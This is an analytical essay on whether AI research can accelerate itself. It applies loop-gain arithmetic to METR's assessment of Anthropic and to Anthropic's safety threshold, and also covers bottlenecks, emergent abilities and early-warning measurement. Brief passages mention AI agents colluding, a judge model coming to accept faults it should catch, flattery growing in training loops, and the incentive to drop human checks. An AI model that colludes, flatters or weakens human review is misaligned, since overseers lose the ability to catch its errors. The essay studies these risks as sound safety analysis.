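An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more research effort produced 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity would be 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so the loop gain is the product of the elasticities around a closed loop. If a loop has two links with elasticities of 0.5 and 1.2, a 1% deviation comes back as 0.6%.

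*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, divides the research loop into three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The paper measures algorithms by how little computing power they need to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Acceleration sustains itself if

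return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of extra research effort. It already accounts for discoveries getting harder. When the product is above one, algorithms improve at a rising rate even with a fixed number of people and chips. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Below one, growth slows unless outside inputs keep increasing.

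Whether AI progress can sustain itself is a different question from whether AI can do all the research. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow if discoveries got harder faster than its models improved. The loop gain could also exceed one while people still do part of the work.

### How far the estimates are from one

Cunningham and colleagues take two of the three terms from existing data. By one common estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort has grown about as fast, because each year leading companies doubled or tripled their staff and the world's stock of AI chips more than tripled. The return to research, which is the ratio of those two growth rates, is about 1.

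For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models trained with 1% more computing power have tended to score about 0.065 points higher. If better algorithms help as much as more computing power does, and capability is defined as e^ECI, the third term is 6.5.

That leaves the response of research effort to capability, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

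The evidence on this term is thin. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold uplift in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% per point, and

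gain = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period. They also think a fourfold uplift is very likely too high. But the average could hide a recent rise, as happens under other assumptions about the uplift.

| Uplift in research effort | Points over which it arrived | Increase per point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 | 4% | 0.28 |
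| 4 times | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 4 times | 8 | 17% | 1.13 |

If the first eight points brought no uplift and the last eight brought all of it, the loop's gain would already be above one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. However, the staff were describing their own work, and research needs experiments as well as labour. If labour makes up half of research effort, a fourfold uplift to labour only doubles the total, as in the first row.

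The return to research is just as uncertain. The next table holds the uplift at fourfold over 16 points and varies only the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues collected these estimates from other studies.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Increase per point needed | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
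| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop gain is above one even if what AI does for researchers stays the same. However, research effort may be growing faster than the threefold rate used here, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by models had grown 100-fold in six months.

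Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without asking anyone about productivity. A company can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running models gives the response of research effort to capability. At 30%, the loop's gain reaches one when about half of research spending goes on running models. At 15%, the gain stays just below one even if all research spending does. Companies don't publish this share, and the estimate of what a better model is worth dates from 2023, well before current research agents.

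### Rapid progress with a gain below one

Burtsev reaches a similar condition from stability theory. His ratio is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much one unit of extra capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder the next unit is to achieve. Suppose that one more unit of capability could make research 12% more productive, that two thirds of the benefit gets through, and that the next unit is 10% harder. Then R is 0.8. If the company reorganized its work so that 90% of the benefit got through, R would be 1.08, and the same model would be part of a self-amplifying loop. Slow human review lowers χ, so it holds back improvements as well as errors.

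In Burtsev's basic model, more staff, chips or money speed up research but leave R unchanged. A faster laboratory gets the benefits of each discovery sooner, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner.

As in the basic equation, a loop with a gain g below one multiplies the effect of hiring, new chips and other outside inputs. Once growth has settled, the capability index rises

1/(1 − g)

times as fast as it would without the loop, or 2.3 times as fast at a gain of 0.56. If the outside inputs then stopped growing, progress would slow down.

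Saturation can also end a period with R above 1. One version of Burtsev's model sets σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is how far research has progressed toward the limit of the current approach, from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit. If the realized gain χa stays at 4, R starts at 2 and falls to 1 when x reaches 0.5. To keep R above 1 until x reaches 0.8, the realized gain would have to be 10.

### The length of a generation

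Growth per year depends on both the loop gain and the length of a generation. A gain of 1.3 every six months compounds to 1.69 a year, which is faster than a gain of 1.5 every twelve months.

The limit that delay puts on the growth rate in Burtsev's equations is

ln(R)/τ

where τ is the time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity. For R = 1.3 and a half-year cycle, the limit is 0.262/0.5, or 0.52 a year, so a deviation takes at least 16 months to double.

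The table applies his equation to R = 1.3. The first column gives the speed of research, measured as the rate at which growing difficulty would reduce productivity if AI gave no help, so faster research means a higher number.

| Speed of research (per year) | Doubling time, six-month cycle | Doubling time, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 months | 36 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 11 months |
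| No limit | 16 months | 8 months |

Halving the cycle shortens the doubling time by only a fifth at the slow speed, but it matters much more at high speed because most of the time is then spent waiting for the next model.

Some improvements feed back into research sooner than others. Engineers can use a faster program for running experiments the next day, but a better pretraining method may take months to produce a stronger model. More efficient algorithms could also shorten training itself. If the first generation took six months and each later one took 20% less time than the last, ten generations would take 27 months instead of 60. Shorter generations wouldn't raise the gain per generation, so a loop with a gain below one would still damp deviations, but in less time.

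### Laboratories that learn from each other

The earlier example of two developers, each stable alone but unstable together, assumed that they were identical. For two laboratories with different internal gains a and b, both below one, Burtsev's condition for amplification is

c × d > (1 − a)(1 − b)

where c and d measure how strongly each learns from the other. Suppose the leader has a gain of 0.8 and a follower has 0.5. If the leader's improvements help the follower with a strength of 0.6 and help flows back with a strength of 0.2, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.10, so the pair is slightly above one.

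The flow has to go both ways. If nothing came back to the leader, the left side would be zero, and the pair's combined gain would stay below one however much the follower copied. With more laboratories, weaker links are enough to raise the combined gain above one. For example, five identical laboratories with internal gains of 0.4, each learning from each of the other four with a strength of 0.2, have a combined gain of 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2.

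Published research, shared software and staff who change jobs all spread advances between AI companies, and no one has measured how strong these links are. Estimating the gain for a single company could therefore miss amplification across the industry. Secrecy reduces the transfer, but it also hides the evidence outsiders would need to estimate the gain.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

Both problems affect the most direct evidence on the research loop, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

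Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses.

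METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

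METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

The earlier formula for settled growth converts these figures into a loop gain. For example, if the pace is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the gain is 1 − 1.18/1.9, or 0.38.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Gain if AI caused all of the extra pace | Gain if AI caused 80% |
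|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 times | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2.9 times | 0.66 | 0.52 |

These values are close to the 0.56 calculated from the staff survey, but the formula behind them assumes that growth has settled, which probably takes more than a year. Because of that assumption, the formula can't give a gain above one. It also assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. The table therefore shows only that a doubled pace is compatible with a gain well below one.

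Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be raising researchers' productivity to explain the doubled pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. Overall progress depends on algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

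Under the same assumption, a tenfold uplift to labour would raise research effort about 3.2-fold. With Cunningham and colleagues' other two inputs, the loop gain would be above one if that increase arrived over fewer than about 7.5 ECI points, and about 0.47 if it arrived over 16. Newer models have raised the uplift within a few months, so the most recent part of the curve matters more than the average. The public evidence doesn't show how many ECI points that part covers.

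*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour and labour is one of several inputs. Cotra's reasoning also needs a very large uplift to produce a moderate acceleration, but their estimates of that uplift differ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic had estimated about 1.7 times before raising its estimate because of newer internal models.

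Anthropic's models might instead have started improving faster because of a change in training that OpenAI made earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and each company sped up only once, by a similar factor. This explanation is plausible because Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, though the fourth showed no acceleration.

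METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but its reasons are redacted. The public evidence for the speed-up is therefore stronger than the public evidence for its cause. If AI caused only a fifth of the extra pace, the same calculation would give a gain of about 0.1.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Because the threshold measures speed, a company could cross it with a gain of 0.5, or have a gain above one for some time before reaching it.

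### What AI still adds little to

Even at the faster pace, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, according to METR. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon.

The test results that Cunningham and colleagues collect from recent system cards are also uneven. Models generally do better on optimization problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two studies of research ability with differing results. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), models' ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) found weaknesses both in judging what is worth trying and in carrying it out.

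Models with these weaknesses could still provide a large uplift at Anthropic, because people can do the parts of the work that models do badly. But as AI speeds up the rest of the work, the part that only people can do takes up a larger share of the total time, and further gains elsewhere help less.

### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

The best-established reason to expect the loop to limit itself is that discoveries get harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress took ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past discoveries alone don't make new ones easy enough to sustain acceleration.

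Sustaining a faster pace therefore requires research effort to grow faster. With a return to research of 1, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year requires a threefold annual increase in research effort. Doubling that growth rate means a ninefold improvement every year, which requires a ninefold annual increase in effort. If hiring and new chips still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. A one-off uplift from AI, however large, speeds up progress only temporarily.

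Computing power for experiments could become a tighter limit. A researcher with ten times as many ideas can't test them all on the same chips. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, for instance by predicting results or designing smaller tests. The table shows how total research effort responds to more labour when computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming labour and computing power initially matter equally.

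| Research labour | Research effort, moderate substitution | Research effort, poor substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

The middle column uses Cotra's assumption that each extra 1% of labour always adds the same percentage to research effort. In the last column, research effort can never more than double. The first 1% of extra labour adds 0.5% to research effort, but once labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%. The loop gain would fall by the same proportion, about four fifths, without any change in the models.

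*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses differences in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to determine which case applies. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive and suggest that companies could run an experiment, giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

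Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubled pace rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because limited computing power has not prevented more labour from producing about a twofold speed-up. The last column of the table supports this argument if Cotra is right that AI is making algorithms improve two to three times as fast, because research effort in that column never quite doubles. Davidson adds that bottlenecks may still appear later, and considers views that predict this the most plausible bottleneck views. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

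Davidson also replies to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If research labour grew less than METR thinks, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the return to research is higher. This argument is only partly convincing, because if the extra progress came from one unusually productive discovery, such as reasoning training, the return would be high for a while and then fall back.

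Another common reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps most when small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. If every important idea needs a test at the largest scale, and that scale keeps growing, the saving may disappear.

The scale of training could also limit the loop more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. In an extreme case they describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 100 does nothing until the company gets more chips. At that point, the response of capability to algorithms would drop from 6.5 to zero, and the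 loop gain would fall to zero too.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) develop a model in which growth in computing power also drives algorithmic progress. They use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete reliably, and conclude that its growth must be proportional to growth in computing power. But the model assumes that progress can't sustain itself through software alone, so its results aren't evidence against that possibility. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute also fits poorly with strict proportionality.

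Computing power can grow as AI improves, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Suppose each ECI point raises a company's budget by 5%, and computing power makes up half of its research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, the money would add about 0.33 to the gain through larger training runs and 0.16 through more experiments and more copies of the models. With the 0.56 from the research loop, the total gain would be 1.05. The financial part of the loop is slower, since companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

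### Low ceilings and narrow gains

AI may also improve some parts of the research process until there is little left to gain. If the programs that run on AI chips use 50% of the chips' theoretical capacity, improving the programs can at most double their speed. A laboratory could progress faster while it makes such improvements, then return to its old pace.

The same thing happens if AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of training a model. Making one part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a million times as efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole. For a time, each improvement in that part may produce enough new research capability to push the loop gain above one, but the loop gain then falls as the other part comes to dominate the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this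 a growth spurt. The slowdown would be permanent only if AI never learned to improve the second part.

AI research will most likely improve first in areas where results are easy to check, such as making code faster. New model designs are harder to judge because their value may appear only after a long training run. METR's main measurement also comes from well-specified tasks with easily checked results, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum. METR says the connection between performance on its tasks and wider real-world capability is uncertain.

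The loop could continue even if progress is narrow, because it depends only on the abilities that improve AI research. Progress in programming, mathematics and experimental design could keep accelerating while abilities that are harder to test improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could become broad later if the narrow system discovered, for example, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

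## Would a crossing be sudden, and could it be measured in advance?

A loop gain could rise above 1 suddenly in three senses. The gain might jump, say from 0.8 to 1.3 between one model and the next. It might rise smoothly from 0.98 to 1.02, so that deviations stop fading and begin to grow, though at 1.02 a deviation still takes 35 generations to double. Or the loop might change smoothly while a test score jumps, because partial success earns no credit on the test.

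A smooth crossing looks more abrupt when the loop cycles faster. The Millennium Bridge swung about once a second, so it could go through hundreds of cycles in a few minutes with more than the critical number of walkers on it. A training loop that takes six months per cycle would need a century to complete 200 cycles.

### Tests that make smooth progress look abrupt

Emergent abilities are skills that small language models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that most reported cases result from how the tests are scored. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the test requires L correct steps, the score is roughly p^L.

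| Each step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the 20-step task, steady progress looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the leap became a smooth rise. With enough extra test problems, even the small models scored above chance on the original measure. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

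Some sudden jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of exam questions. Even the probability they gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, started to improve only once their error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks on which performance still jumps, including modular arithmetic. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which would not flag four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped together.

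In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the model size and random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. No run succeeded below a minimum size. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

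A developer that trains one very large model per generation sees only one of the outcomes that repeated runs could produce. Suppose a research skill would raise a loop's gain from 0.8 to 1.3, and the chance that a training run acquires it is 10% in one generation, 30% in the next and 60% in the one after. The expected gain rises smoothly, from 0.85 to 0.95 to 1.10, but the actual gain jumps from 0.8 to 1.3 when a run acquires the skill. Training smaller models repeatedly might show that the odds are rising, but not which large run will be the first to acquire it.

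The argument about scoring is also less reassuring for a research loop than for a benchmark. An experiment with 20 necessary steps may be worthless if one is wrong, in which case the all-or-nothing score is what matters. Per-step accuracy would still be worth tracking, because it starts to rise long before the experiments succeed.

### Gradual and abrupt onset

Once R, the gain for a very small deviation, rises above one, the outcome depends on how the gain changes as the deviation grows. With the saturating gain used earlier, R/(1 + x), the deviation x settles at R − 1, so an R of 1.01 produces a deviation of only 0.01.

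Suppose instead that the deviation at first helps itself to grow, with a gain of

R(1 + 2x)/(1 + x²)

This gain rises with x for small deviations and falls for large ones. The table shows where each loop settles if a developer slowly raises R from 0.6 to 1.1, with tiny disturbances along the way, and then lowers it again.

| R | Gradual onset | Abrupt onset, R rising | Abrupt onset, R falling |
|---|---|---|---|
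| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

In the abrupt case, the deviation jumps from zero to about 2 as R passes one. Lowering R back to 0.9 then barely reduces the deviation, which disappears only when the developer lowers R below 0.62. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Such a loop can also damp small deviations while amplifying large ones. At R = 0.9, a deviation of 0.03 fades, but one of 0.1 grows towards 1.74.

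When a judge with a constant preference selects the answers, a habit takes hold gradually, because it has fewer competing habits left to replace as it spreads. The onset can be abrupt only if a deviation weakens its own damping or strengthens its own amplification. For example, a judge that learns from the model's answers may come to accept the fault it should catch, and reviewers who seldom find a mistake may read less carefully. The colluding agents that Han and colleagues studied are the closest to a measured case of abrupt onset, because collusion benefited them only when enough agents joined in.

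Developers have an unusual remedy for hysteresis, because they can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But they can't restore text already on the web, or the judgement of reviewers who have fallen out of practice, in the same way, so a deviation that has spread to either could return after the model is restored.

### When people do only the last few tasks

The best argument for a steep rise in the research loop's gain comes from simple arithmetic about bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over a share f of research work and does it s times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

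1/(1 − f + f/s)

However fast the AI is, this can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Moving from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit from 10 to 100. The effect is much weaker if the AI is only ten times as fast as people, because its own working time soon becomes the bottleneck.

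The gain rises only if each step in capability removes a larger fraction of the remaining human work than the last. If each step automates one more percentage point of the work, then going from 90% to 91% raises the limit by 11%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it. If each step instead removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, the limit rises by the same percentage every time and the gain stays level. By the earlier estimate, the research loop sustains itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 15% to research effort. At the limit, that would require the human share to fall by about 13% per point. The argument for a sudden rise therefore depends on the last human tasks being no harder to automate than the ones before them.

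Forecasts are sensitive to small errors for the same reason. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads research at the company by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Near that point, going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the limit.

Sceptics reply that AI automates tasks unevenly and that new bottlenecks appear. Outsiders can partly check one case, which comes from the discussion of Thomas Kwa's post on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. If work other than coding took half the time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the output of useful code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code, so either other work took at most an eighth of the time, engineers now do less of it for each piece of code, or much of the extra code adds little.

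Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a researcher told METR people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon can still wait for a training run.

Checking can become a bottleneck too. Suppose that for every task AI takes over, people spend 5% of the task's original time checking the work. The limit on speedup is then about 7 times at 90% automation and 17 times at 99%, and it can't exceed 20 times even if AI does everything except the checking. A company at 99% could raise its limit from 17 to 100 times by dropping the checks, so the incentive to stop checking is strongest when people do the least other work. Stopping would both raise the gain of the capability loop and remove damping from the error loop.

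### Planting a small deviation

Engineers measure the gain of a circuit by putting in a small known signal and observing what comes back. Developers could do the same with a training loop by training two lines of models in parallel, adding examples of a recognizable habit to one line's training data, and treating both lines identically from then on. The difference between the lines is the deviation, and its ratio from one generation to the next is the gain.

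Suppose the habit appears in 20% of one line's answers and 10% of the other's, and that the true gain is 0.9. With 10,000 answers from each model, the estimate after one generation has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 1.03, which is too wide to tell whether the deviation is fading. After five generations, the interval narrows to between 0.87 and 0.93. These intervals account only for randomness from sampling answers. Training adds more randomness, as shown by the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, so the developer would need several pairs of lines.

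Training five generations of the largest models takes years and costs far too much to run in duplicate. It is more practical to measure the gain in small models and short loops, like the ten-generation chain of models with a preference for owls. In that chain the gain rose toward one over the generations, so even a careful early estimate would have been too low for later generations.

A harmless habit, such as overusing a particular proverb, may fade because nothing rewards it, while flattery grows in the same loop. Developers would therefore have to plant traits that resemble the ones they fear, using research models kept out of the main pipeline. They would also have to try deviations of several sizes, since a small one can fade in a loop where a larger one grows.

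For a capability loop, a company could give a better model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before other teams and compare their results. That would measure how much the extra capability helps research. The company would still have to estimate how much the extra research increases capability.

### Slower recovery and larger swings

It may also be possible to detect that a loop is near unity gain without planting a signal. Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. The effects of old disturbances linger as new ones arrive, so the system's fluctuations grow. If each generation of a training loop adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, the variance of the deviation settles at 1/(1 − g²).

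| Loop gain g | Generations for a deviation to halve | Variance of the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test of these signs on a whole lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added top predators to destabilize the food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. But it was already reorganizing when they appeared, so the experiment is better evidence for detecting a transition early than for predicting one before it starts.

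Ecologists have also documented abrupt shifts without slowing down beforehand, and slowing down that led to no shift. The equations for training loops allow both. If the gain jumps from 0.5 to 1.2 between two generations, the loop spends no time near one, so there is no slowing down to detect. In the abrupt example above, a single large disturbance at R = 0.9 can push the deviation too far to shrink back, while the gain for small deviations stays the same. Noisier inputs can cause false alarms, because a 41% increase in the size of the random errors doubles the variance without changing the gain. Slowing down can also precede both gradual and abrupt onset, so a developer can't use it to predict which will occur.

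The small number of model generations is an even greater obstacle. Estimating a gain of 0.9 from natural fluctuations alone, with a standard error of 0.05, takes about 76 generations, and no company has trained that many comparable models. A single training run has thousands of steps, so developers could track how quickly entropy or the frequency of a habit recovers after a small disturbance. These warning signs are therefore likely to be more useful for drift within a run than for drift from one model to the next.

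### Pipelines that keep changing

All these methods assume that the loop has a gain to measure. Developers change the data, the graders and the training method in every generation, so a critic can fairly object that a gain estimated on one pipeline is meaningless for the next.

The gain can be treated as local, with a separate value for each generation. A deviation is then multiplied by the product of these values. If the gains in four successive generations are 0.5, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.5, the deviation ends at 0.84 of its original size, even though the average gain is above one. The gain can therefore exceed one in some generations without the loop running away. The long-run outcome depends on the geometric average of the gains, which is 0.96 here.

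Coupled loops also need to be measured together, because two loops inside one company can sustain each other just as two laboratories can. Suppose that 70% of a bias in the data and 60% of a bias in the graders carry over to the next generation. If the data also pick up 40% of the graders' bias, and the graders pick up 30% of the data's, the two loops together have a gain of exactly one. A company that tested each loop separately would measure gains of 0.7 and 0.6 and conclude that both were well below one.

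Local gains below one do not guarantee stability when the pipeline changes between generations. Suppose one pipeline halves the biases of both the data and the graders, but also adds twice the graders' bias to the data. A second pipeline halves both biases too, but adds twice the data's bias to the graders. If the developer always uses the same pipeline, every deviation eventually fades. If the developer alternates between them, starting with the first, a grader bias of 1 grows to 4.25 after two generations and about 19 after four.

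A stricter test is whether every pipeline shrinks every possible mixture of biases within a single generation, all measured on the same scale. If so, any sequence of those pipelines shrinks them too. Both pipelines in the last example would fail this test, because each lets some mixtures grow at first. Developers can't try every mixture, so in practice they would check that the worst one they can find shrinks.

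### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

No AI company has published a measured loop gain for its own development. The closest thing to a warning threshold is the one for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration means the doubled pace described earlier, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". The fastest earlier rate must have lasted at least three model generations, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

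Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power ordinarily grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. It criticized a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and said Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. It also asked for indicators that would give earlier notice. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models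 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

METR's November review found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but it was a close call. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Brinsa adds that, according to the private report, its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the exact date of a crossing means little.

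It is harder to tell from outside whether the faster pace was a single step or a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time step, but the trend looks different once METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa cautions that a slow period before late 2025 may exaggerate the increase. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

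In its first filing to go public, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, it added in a revision on 2 November that this had already happened. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

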